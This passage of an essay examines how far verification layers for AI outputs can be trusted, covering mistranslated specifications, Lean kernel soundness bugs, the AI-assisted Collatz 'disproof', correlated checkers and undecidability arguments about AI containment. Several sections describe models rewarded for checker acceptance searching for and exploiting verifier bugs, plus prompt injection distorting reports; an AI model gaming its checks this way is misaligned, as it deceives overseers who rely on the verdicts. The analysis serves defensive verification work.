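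Lean's error messages made the agent much better at writing statements that compile, but somewhat worse at preserving the intended meaning. Giving GPT-5.2 only this feedback raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203. The number that also passed rose from 45 to 127, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. A model can often fix a compilation error by changing what the statement means.

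Zhang and colleagues also tested Aristotle, a system whose makers guarantee "no hallucinations". It translated 53 statements into valid Lean, but a majority of human reviewers judged 6 of the translations (11 per cent) unfaithful, and the guarantee doesn't cover these errors.

Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted about 83 per cent of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had one attempt and no tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and found real errors in only 4. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the overall error rate is unknown. The textbooks are also freely available online, so both models may have seen them in training. The improvement is still large. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) cites earlier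 work in which a strong model translated only 38 of 150 statements perfectly.

High scores may also depend on which sentences the test includes. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports accuracies of 96.4 and 100 per cent on two strict test sets for translating English into a logic for the order of events. Before testing, the researchers removed 48.43 per cent of the existing benchmark data because they found ambiguities and inconsistencies. Real users will still send ambiguous sentences, and AWS advises customers to have their software ask for clarification when this happens, for example when someone writes "Can they take leave?" without making clear who "they" are.

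Mistranslating a sentence into a formal statement changes what the checker checks, so the checker cannot reject the mistranslation as it would a bad proposal. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with formal checkers, defends machine translation on the ground that the translator is only part of the proposer and a sound checker still decides what to accept. This preserves the guarantee for the formal statement, but not for the sentence a person reads.

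### Letting the user read the specification

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, argue that only the user can confirm that a specification matches the user's intent, since nobody else knows what it is. Their system, Astrogator, therefore places a formal query between the prompt and the program, written in a language close enough to English for a non-programmer to read. It works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers over a network. If a user asks to move a file, the query might be:

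```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word `remote` specifies that the file's source and destination are both on the computer being configured, not on the one that sends the commands. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models to copy a file, without specifying which computer it was on. They meant the computer being configured, but all six models wrote only programs that copied the file from the computer sending the commands. Comparing several translations, as Amazon does, would not catch a misreading that all the models share.

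The query also leaves out details that a user couldn't check. For example, to install NumPy system-wide on the Debian operating system, a program must use the package name `python3-numpy`. The query contains only `numpy`, and a hand-built database supplies the full name.

In the experiment, the six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and tests on virtual machines classified 334 of them as correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of these, or 83 per cent, and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones, or 92 per cent. The 70 incorrect programs it accepted made up about a fifth of all the programs it accepted. Of the 70, 61 would have worked under some extra assumption, such as that a certain user account already existed. Of the 70, 49 came from a single file-copying task. They copied the file from the wrong computer, which gives the right result if both computers have the same file.

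Astrogator can show these assumptions to the user, who would probably reject most of the unreasonable ones, but the experiment skipped that step. The researchers also wrote all the queries by hand. The results therefore show how well the verifier works with a good specification, but not how often a model would write a bad one or a user would approve it.

Seven of the accepted programs also did something unwanted. One request was to create a file if it didn't already exist, and four programs overwrote the file when it did. The query required the program to create a missing file but didn't forbid it from changing an existing one.

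### What nobody specified

In a better-known case of a missing specification, an AI converted a compression library to Lean, with a proof that decompression restores the original data. A researcher later fuzzed the library, running it on large numbers of random or malformed inputs, and found two bugs.

One bug was in the archive parser, which reads a compressed file's structure and could run out of memory. Nobody had verified the parser. The theorem covers data that the library itself has compressed, but an attacker can send any file. The other bug was a heap buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of the memory set aside for it. This bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, not in the library or Lean's kernel.

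Programmers then argued about whether anyone had found a bug in verified software. The theorem is still true, and fixing the runtime and parser requires no change to it. But a person whose computer crashes has run the whole program, including the parts without a proof. Since both sides accepted that the bugs were real, their disagreement was about what "the program" means. A claim of verification should therefore name the theorem and the code it covers. Testers have the same problem, since they also have to decide what to test and what counts as a correct result.

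### A dispute over verified cryptography

In February 2026, Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software, published vulnerabilities in libraries by CE Labs, a company that sells formally verified cryptography. In one, a counter could return to zero and cause the software to reuse a number that must never be used twice with the same key. CE Labs replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports three more errors, two in the specification and one in a proof.

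All three errors concern ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The first was in the specification of a step that multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and rounding down. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 (rounded down) and belongs in the reverse step. If d is 1 and x is 0, the result should be 0, but the specification gives 1,664 ÷ 2 = 832. The program used the right number. The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption, and the program was again correct. The third was a lemma claiming that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit.

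A complete check would have exposed these errors, because a sound verifier can't prove that a correct program matches a wrong formula or that 4,095 fits into one bit. But Symbolic Software found that the project's default settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them, while the documentation listed the code as verified. CE Labs' statement is therefore defensible only if "verified code" excludes code whose proofs the verifier skipped. Symbolic Software is a party to a bitter dispute, but it quotes the lines in question, so others can check them.

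If the program had contained the same wrong number as the specification, a complete check would have succeeded without revealing the error. The only protection against this is to compare the specification with the published standard. The comparison can be easier in pure mathematics. For the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, Lean's library already contained a statement written by other people.

Researchers who build such tools often describe them more cautiously than the companies that sell them. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) presents a workflow in which AI agents translate a program and its documentation into a verifier's language. It warns that the result "should not be construed as end-to-end formal verification", because nobody has formally confirmed all the translations. An and colleagues at AWS also list subtle translation errors among their product's limitations. They address these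 by having experts review the rules, and they expect better models to translate better while symbolic reasoning continues to provide mathematical guarantees. They may well be right, but those guarantees will still cover only the reasoning done after the translation.

### Proofs from a database

Even if the translation is perfect, a wrong database entry has the same effect as an out-of-date timetable. Suppose the airline adopts reading A and its database records a delay of six hours, but the flight was only four hours late. The checker then gives a valid proof that the passenger is due a refund, although she isn't. What the checker has established is this:

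**If every database entry used in the proof is true, the answer is true.**

Checking whether the entries are true requires evidence from outside the logic, such as the airport's own records. A checker can detect that two records contradict each other but not which one is right. Also, if the software treats a flight with no recorded delay as punctual, it can "prove" that a passenger has no claim only because nobody has entered the delay yet.

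A layer can avoid some of this by outputting a weaker claim. It could fill in a fixed template directly from the database, such as "According to our records at 9 a.m., your flight left six hours late". This sentence is true even if the record is wrong, as long as the software copies the entry correctly. If a language model writes the sentence instead, it may misreport the verdict. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* measures this gap under prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text the model reads, and describes a way to enforce agreement between the verdict and the report.

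### A statistical guarantee

Most factual questions have no database that settles them. For these, conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024, offers a weaker guarantee. The method splits a model's answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example by measuring how often the model repeats the claim when asked the same question again. It then deletes every claim that does not score above a threshold. People set the threshold using questions whose answers they have checked by hand.

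Suppose they check the answers to nine questions. For each answer, they write down the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if every claim is true. In ascending order, the nine results are:

0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.47, 0.58, 0.71, 0.90

To have at least an 80 per cent chance that a new answer contains no false claim, they use the eighth number, 0.71, as the threshold. The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows its score. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, this score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of the ten it is no higher than 0.71, so the method deletes every false claim. (Ties can only improve the odds.)

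In general, with n checked answers and a permitted failure rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For a failure rate of 10 per cent, k is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.90. For 5 per cent, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method would have to delete every claim. It needs at least 19 checked answers to keep any claims at that rate.

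Suppose a model writes that the Titanic sank in 1912 (score 0.95) and had 3,000 people on board (score 0.40). With a threshold of 0.71, the method keeps the first claim and deletes the second, which is false. If the false claim had scored 0.80, the user would have seen it.

Like a restricted guarantee, this one makes no assumption about how good the model is. If the scores are poor, the method deletes more. But it assumes that future questions resemble the checked ones, so it fails if an attacker chooses the questions or if users start asking about something new. It also depends on the people who marked the claims as true or false, who can be wrong. Finally, the guarantee holds only on average. At a failure rate of 20 per cent, up to 200 of every 1,000 answers can be expected to contain a false claim, and the method does not identify which ones.

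## Can the checker be trusted, and does Gödel's second theorem undermine it?

Every restricted guarantee based on proofs assumes that the checker is sound, and that assumption could be wrong in two ways. The checker's rules might allow a contradiction, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent proof assistant can't prove its own rules consistent. Or the rules might be consistent, but the program that applies them might have a bug. The failures that came to light in Lean in 2026 were bugs of this kind.

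### A proof of consistency from the system itself

Lean has a proposition called `False`, which should have no proof. If Lean's rules allowed one, they would be inconsistent, and Lean could prove every statement, so its proofs would assure nothing. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, therefore call a statement "assured" only relative to a formal system. Somebody must have a derivation of the statement in that system, and the system must be consistent and fixed before anyone chooses the statement.

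Gödel's second theorem implies that if Lean's rules are consistent, no proof that follows them can show that they are consistent. If the rules are inconsistent, every statement has a proof, including the statement that they are consistent. So a valid proof in Lean that Lean's rules are consistent would show that they are inconsistent.

The lack of such a proof is therefore no evidence against Lean. The evidence for Lean's consistency just has to come from outside Lean.

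### What Lean's logic rests on

Most of that evidence consists of relative consistency proofs, which show that if an old theory is consistent, so is a new one. The usual method is to build a model of the new theory inside the old one. This means matching each notion of the new theory with an object of the old one so that the new theory's axioms become theorems of the old theory. Any contradiction in the new theory would then translate into a contradiction in the old one.

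Mario Carneiro built a model of Lean's logic inside set theory in *The Type Theory of Lean*. He started from ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, and had to add inaccessible cardinals. Roughly, an inaccessible cardinal is a size, larger than that of the set of whole numbers, that ZFC's operations can't reach from smaller sets, either by collecting all the subsets of a set or by merging fewer than that many sets. The sets built below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy ZFC's axioms, so if such a cardinal exists, ZFC is consistent. By the second theorem, a consistent ZFC therefore can't prove that one exists.

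Lean needs these cardinals because it arranges its types in an endless series of levels, called universes, each of which is itself a member of the next. It uses levels because a single type of all types would lead to a contradiction. Carneiro's model needs more inaccessible cardinals as it covers more levels, but any one proof uses only finitely many levels and so needs only finitely many of the cardinals. The complete theory behind the model, ZFC∞, is ZFC plus, for each natural number n, an axiom stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

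Benjamin Werner had already done the reverse in 1997 by building models of set theory with n inaccessible cardinals inside a type theory much like Lean's. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that the two results together show that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC∞ is. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a report on a software verification project, describes Lean's logic as "just slightly stronger" than ZF.

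A contradiction in Lean's rules would thus imply one in ZFC∞, a theory that set theorists have studied for decades. This is good evidence that Lean's rules are consistent, but it isn't a proof free of assumptions. Proving that ZFC∞ is consistent takes a stronger theory, such as one with a further inaccessible cardinal above all the others. Proving that theory consistent takes a stronger one still, and so on without end. At some point one has to rely on mathematicians' long experience with these axioms and on the picture of sets that the axioms describe.

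### When consistency is enough

For some theorems, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, a proof that follows the checker's rules guarantees the theorem is true as long as those rules are consistent. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, four particular numbers would form a counterexample, and Lean could confirm it by a finite calculation. If Lean's rules also allowed a proof of the theorem, they would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to every claim that a particular program never halts.

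It doesn't cover the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If the pairs stopped somewhere, no finite calculation would reveal it, so a consistent theory could in principle prove the conjecture even if it were false. Bresolin and Mamino use this conjecture to show why it isn't enough that two theories are consistent under the same conditions. ZFC and "ZFC, plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent" meet that requirement, but they note that a proof in the second theory would hardly persuade anyone.

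They therefore prove something stronger about Lean:

**Lean's logic proves a sentence of second-order arithmetic if and only if ZFC∞ proves the same sentence in its usual set-theoretic form.**

Second-order arithmetic is about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. It can also express claims about real numbers and most of the functions in everyday mathematics, though not about all functions on the real numbers at once. The proof uses the two models. If ZFC∞ proves a sentence, Lean can prove that the sentence is true in Werner's model. Bresolin and Mamino then show, in Lean, that the whole numbers in that model match Lean's own, so the sentence is true of Lean's numbers too. The other direction uses Carneiro's model in a similar way.

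So a mathematician who accepts ZFC∞ should also accept the twin prime conjecture if a proof of it follows Lean's rules. Many program proofs need much weaker assumptions. The proof for the division program described earlier, for example, needs only facts that Peano arithmetic can prove, and ZF proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. That proof would still be valid if someone found a contradiction involving inaccessible cardinals.

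### The record before 2026

A soundness bug is an error in the kernel that lets somebody prove false statements. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration that used Lean to study algebraic laws, notes that somebody can use such a bug to produce a proof of `False` that the kernel certifies. Carneiro (2016) wrote in *Talk on Formal Verification* that people usually demonstrate soundness bugs this way.

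Tests are even less helpful than usual for finding soundness bugs. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a Lean checker written in Lean, Carneiro explains that these bugs are rare and generally occur where the developer didn't consider that something could go wrong.

For many years the record was nevertheless very good. According to the published version of *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. In the 2016 exchange, Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, said that as far as he knew nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. He had written earlier on the Isabelle mailing list, in a thread with Matthias Schmalz, that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models,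 incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

These remarks date from a time when people wrote the proofs and usually wanted to know whether their theorems were true. Someone like that who stumbled on a bug in the checker would probably report it. A language model rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof has no such reason to avoid exploiting bugs, and by 2026 models had become good at finding them.

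### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026 an experiment by the computer scientist Tristan Stérin produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and others in unofficial checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel.

In July, Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, released *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. This is possible because Lean lets users extend the language with their own programs, which run while Lean processes the file. But such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the bug gave attackers little that was new.

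Lean FRO recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted people or models. Comparator extracts the proof as plain data and checks it separately, so code in the author's files can't interfere. It also compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but the next bug did.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean accepted it, as did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

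Kumar's proof exploited two unrelated bugs, according to the official postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel failed to check certain arguments when one data type was defined with the help of another. Nanoda checked those arguments but failed to check a name in a different kind of expression. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and it was fixed before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the Nanoda report.

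De Moura calls the Lean error "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". This seems right, since the fix added a check that Lean's rules already required. He also argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because this proof needed a separate bug in each program. But he says users must keep both programs up to date. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release with the fix, gives the same advice to anyone who must guard against malicious proofs.

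### More bugs in August and September

Developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three further soundness problems. One of them could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as Nanoda.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another three, which he had found with the company's internal models. All three needed a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to somebody checking a stranger's proof but not to somebody who only compiles their own ordinary code. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released on 14 September, repaired them:

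| What failed | The repair | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Because of a cache, the kernel's verdict on whether two expressions are equal could depend on its earlier verdicts | A simpler cache that stores each verdict separately | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| A test for whether something is a proposition answered "no" to a malformed term | The kernel now rejects the term | Nanoda accepted the bogus proof; Lean FRO believes that Lean4Lean doesn't have the bug |
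| A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt the computer's memory | An object whose counter overflows is now frozen | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The cache bug is distantly connected to undecidability. No algorithm can recognize all equalities that hold by definition, so the kernel's test is incomplete and may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. The cache, not this incompleteness, made the kernel unsound. It put all three expressions into one group, so the kernel would confirm that a equals c if it had already compared the other pairs. The same question could then get different answers at different times, and a carefully built input used this to prove `False`.

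The bug that allowed Trail of Bits to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem was outside the kernel. Lean can settle some claims by running compiled code and trusting the result. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different results for extremely large positions, and anything can be proved from that disagreement. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. In the meantime, checking the proof's list of axioms was enough to expose it, because trusting compiled code adds an extra axiom to the list.

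SMT solvers have had the same kind of trouble. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes an error the company found and fixed in cvc5, a widely used solver. A misplaced overflow check could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

### Two checkers that each err once in a thousand

It seems obvious that two checkers are safer than one, and they usually are. How much safer depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that checkers A and B each wrongly accept one bogus proof in 1,000. The chance that both accept a bogus proof is:

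**P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)**

If checkers A and B each accept one in 1,000 bogus proofs and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a given bogus proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If B shares some of A's errors and accepts a tenth of the bogus proofs that A accepts, the chance is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. If B is an exact copy of A, the chance is still one in 1,000.

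Real checkers fall somewhere in between. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug too, because Carneiro adapted that part from the official kernel. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules can also overlook the same case. Nanoda is a separate program in another language, but in September it accepted the same malformed term as Lean.

The calculation also assumes that the bogus proofs are chosen without regard to the checkers. This assumption fails if a model searches for a proof they will accept. Even if the model only guesses at random and the checkers' errors are independent, a million attempts give it a 63 per cent chance of getting a bogus proof past both.

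The model can search for the two bugs separately, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average for each checker. If it can then combine the bugs in one proof, it needs about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. It can't always combine them, because every false step has to get past both checkers, but Kumar's proof shows that it is sometimes possible. Once the model has found such a proof, that proof passes both checkers every time, however rare their errors are on ordinary proofs.

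This also limits Kang and Kim's theorem that when a verifier checks a model's proposals, a "yes" is always correct, however bad the model is. Their proof assumes that the verifier judges every candidate correctly. If the verifier has a bug, the model's ability matters, because a better model is more likely to find the bug.

### Making the checker more trustworthy

The oldest defence is a small kernel. HOL Light, another proof assistant, has a kernel of about 400 lines, and the programming language prevents any code outside it from creating a theorem. Lean's kernel does more, including handling inductive types. These are data types defined by the ways of building their members, such as lists. The Collatz bug and several other problems that developers fixed that summer were in this part of the kernel. Paulson responded to the Collatz affair with a post on his blog, Machine Logic, titled *Why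 is it all in the kernel?* Lean FRO has begun work on a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates inductive types into simpler constructions for separate checking. It caught both exploits of the cache bug.

Running several checkers helps even though their errors are correlated. If a layer releases a proof only when all of them accept it, an extra checker can reduce coverage but can't let more bogus proofs through. Lean FRO (2026) adds in a slide that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". The Equational Theories Project also replayed its proofs from scratch, partly with Lean4Lean. Replaying matters because a proof may rely on earlier results that a program added to Lean's memory without the kernel checking them.

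A more ambitious approach is to prove the checker correct. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro is working towards a proof that his checker follows Lean's rules, and the work has uncovered one soundness bug, since fixed. The proof is unfinished, and the missing parts include nested inductive types. So the Collatz bug was in an unverified part of Lean4Lean, much as CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its unverified parts.

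Gödel's second theorem limits what Lean can prove about itself. Lean can prove that a checker program accepts only what Lean's rules allow. But if Lean is consistent, it can't prove that those rules never allow a proof of `False`, because that would prove its own consistency. A verified checker therefore removes doubt about bugs in the program but not about the rules, for which one still has to turn to ZFC∞.

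Candle, which Kumar helped to write, is a version of HOL Light whose correctness proof goes further, down to the machine code that the processor runs. The proof was carried out in another proof assistant, HOL4, and it assumes that the processor works as its formal model describes. Kumar's company uses Candle, so he had a commercial reason to publicize a flaw in Lean, but anyone could check the flaw.

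Checking a proof always requires trusting some software and hardware. Lean's kernel uses a library called GMP for arithmetic on very large numbers, and Lean 4.34.0 will not build with old versions of GMP because their bugs could make Lean unsound in rare cases. The runtime, the operating system and the memory chips could also cause errors. Running different checkers on different machines protects against many such faults, since a fault would have to produce the same wrong verdict on every machine to go unnoticed.

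### How long would a false proof survive?

Two months after these repairs, Lean FRO declared "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, partly because several kernels had accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel "is unlikely to be present in another". That is true of most bugs, but the malformed term shows that it isn't true of all.

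Two specialists have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will soon fool experts. The one who expects it to happen wins if, within a year, somebody publishes such a proof that passes comparator, is discussed by at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes at least 48 hours to be exposed. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

The bettor who expects a bogus proof to succeed has a background in computer security and formal methods. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, keeps producing models that cheat. He also sees strong financial pressure to train models on tasks that a program can verify, and considers theorem proving the best source of such tasks. He thinks attackers may find flaws nobody has imagined, since some known attacks exploit the physics of memory chips.

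His opponent, who writes and reviews extensions to Lean, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. But he thinks an exploit has to do something unusual that experts can find. For example, when someone writes the malformed declaration from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Experts can also examine the exported proof in many ways.

He seems to have the better argument when proofs are short. The Collatz "disproof" immediately drew suspicion, and within three days of its publication Gopinathan had reduced it to a few lines. A single bad step among millions of lines would be much harder to find, especially if everyone expected the theorem to be true.

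Mathematicians can wait for a kernel to be repaired, because they can then recheck old proofs and withdraw any theorem whose proof fails. A verification layer often acts on a verdict at once. If it has wrongly released a program to control a machine, rechecking the program with a repaired kernel can reveal the mistake but can't undo what the machine has done.

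## Can the model itself be proved never to err on any input?

People could try to prove that the model meets its specification on every input, instead of checking each output as it appears. They could recheck such a proof with several proof-checking kernels before the model produced any output.

Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm that decides whether an arbitrary program ever errs, but it doesn't rule out a proof that one particular model never does. Many arguments that AI can't be verified apply a result about all programs to a single system.

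### Programs that harm if they halt

The best-known of these arguments is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint of the 2021 article mentioned earlier. It uses this program:

```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm_humans()
```

T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself. The program therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a general test for harm would solve the halting problem.

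To extend this argument to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program and that one of its possible operations harms people. But being able to run a program is different from running it. If the machine runs whatever program its input contains, it does harm when somebody gives it `halt_harm` and a program that halts. We can tell that this machine is unsafe without an algorithm, but the question of which inputs are dangerous is undecidable. If the designers built the machine to refuse such inputs, the reduction no longer applies.

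Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think it can't help with superintelligence, partly because programmers would write one in a Turing-complete language, one that can express every algorithm. But Verus verifies programs written in Rust, which is also Turing-complete. They compare containment with the Busy Beaver problem, noting that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. Eight years later the Coq proof had settled every five-state machine, although no general method can settle machines of every size.

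Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to their use of Rice's theorem. The theorem covers only what a program outputs, while safety may also depend on how it computes. Fox's example is a machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it and then gives a harmless answer. Another machine could give the same answers without writing the secret, and only that one would count as contained. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether containment in this sense is decidable. The objection is fair, but containment could still be undecidable for other reasons, and Fox suspects that it is.

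### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. It defines an alignment property as a set of computable functions, and a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides, for every program, whether the function it computes is in the set. Rice's theorem implies that no such verifier exists if some computable functions are in the set and others aren't.

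He then concludes that evaluating such a property "of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) This goes too far if it refers to one given system, for the same reason that Goldbach's conjecture isn't undecidable in Turing's sense. Gumbau Mezquita later says that exhaustive search can decide safety for any one fixed, finite system. He thinks this isn't enough, for two reasons.

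A guarantee might be required to hold on all possible hardware. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list every logical sentence that is true in all finite structures. For any program, there is a sentence that is true in all finite structures exactly when no finite record shows the program halting. An algorithm that listed all the true sentences would therefore confirm every true claim that a program never halts, which is impossible. But a developer needs to prove only one sentence about one design, and that may be easy. The proof for the division program, for example, covers whole numbers of every size without checking each size separately.

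The other reason is that an AGI may rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita models this as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that if the rule sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its successor will keep its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe.

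The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose "safe" means that a program stops on every input and returns an even number, and that each program g is replaced by this successor:

```
successor(y):
    if g(0) is a multiple of 4:
        return g(y) + 4
    else:
        return 1
```

A program that always returns 2 is safe, but its successor always returns 1 and isn't. The rule can therefore destroy safety, and it also meets the theorem's other conditions. If the first program instead always returns 4, its successors always return 8, then 12, then 16, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, but adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another multiple of 4, which proves that every version in the endless series is safe.

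A real system could get a similar guarantee from a checker that it can't alter. The checker would accept a new version only with a proof that the version meets the specification. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and points out that it would block safe changes whose proofs are too long. This loss of coverage may be serious for a system whose value lies in improving itself.

He also argues that having one AGI supervise another only moves the problem, since a supervisor that can fully audit an AGI must be an AGI itself. This overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Lean's kernel could check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that it could never have found. A further theorem, that some unsafe system can always get past a verifier with limited time, assumes that the verifier only tests the system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. A verifier that reads the program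 can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the termination checker for counting loops did.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Even so, some properties of such a system may be easy to prove. For example, an interpreter that can run every program is as expressive as a computer can be, but programmers can prove that it never writes outside its own memory.

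### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary AI systems, so they propose building systems that are easier to check. Engineers would start with a few components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way. Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt, because they think this makes its other properties decidable.

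Halting alone isn't enough for that. Take any program p and write:

```
f(n):
    run p for n steps
    if p has stopped: return 0
    else: return 1
```

This program halts on every input, and it returns 0 on some input if and only if p halts. An algorithm that could determine whether any always-halting program ever returns 0 would therefore solve the halting problem. The question becomes decidable if the input has a fixed maximum length, as in the main example of Melo and colleagues. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a program can run the system on each and check the result. A fixed limit on the total number of steps also works, because a program can read at most a million symbols in a million steps.

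Melo and colleagues recognize that such a search is impractical. As a more practical method, they suggest running a "judge" function on each output and replacing anything it rejects with a fixed output that it accepts. This is a verification layer, and the replacement is a form of abstention. The guarantee holds for any model that halts, but they say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

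Language models already halt because developers limit the number of tokens they generate. But an agent, a program that repeatedly calls the model and acts on its replies, may never halt. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that shuts the agent down after a set number of steps. They also describe giving the agent a goal that includes a growing penalty for running time, such as reward − αe^(βt), where t is the running time. With a maximum reward of 100, α = 1 and β = 0.1 per minute, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 46 minutes. The penalty will make the agent stop only if the agent really pursues that goal, while the counter works whatever the agent pursues. Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned but doesn't make the system aligned.

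### How many prompts would a full search have to cover?

A language model with fixed weights, fixed numerical precision and a limited context length is a finite object. If it always picks the most probable token, each prompt has exactly one reply, and the model could in principle be written out as a table of prompts and replies. Every property of the table that a program can check entry by entry is decidable.

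The table would be very long. With 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, the number of prompts is:

**100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5000**

A computer that tested 10^18 prompts a second would need 10^4982 seconds to finish, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even testing every three-token prompt would take about 32 years at a million prompts a second. For a context of a million tokens, the number of possible prompts rises to 10^5,000,000.

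These numbers show how much work it would take to try every prompt, not how long the shortest proof would be. Melo and colleagues mention a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If its last step forces every number into the range from 0 to 1, we can prove that its output is always in that range without checking any pictures.

The assumption that the model always picks the most probable token matters because the usual method of calculating probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, apart from rounding. A model that samples from all tokens can therefore produce any text, however unlikely, so nobody can prove that it will never write a particular false sentence. Such a proof is possible only if the sampling procedure excludes some tokens, and it has to cover that procedure as well as the weights.

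Gödel's incompleteness theorem isn't an obstacle for a finite table. If a checkable claim about the table is true, the record of checking every entry is a proof of it, though one that nobody could write down. In other systems, a safety property can hold without having a proof. Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees a proof only for sentences that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms. The sentence "p never halts" can be true of the ordinary whole numbers but false in another structure that satisfies the same axioms, and then it has no proof from those axioms.

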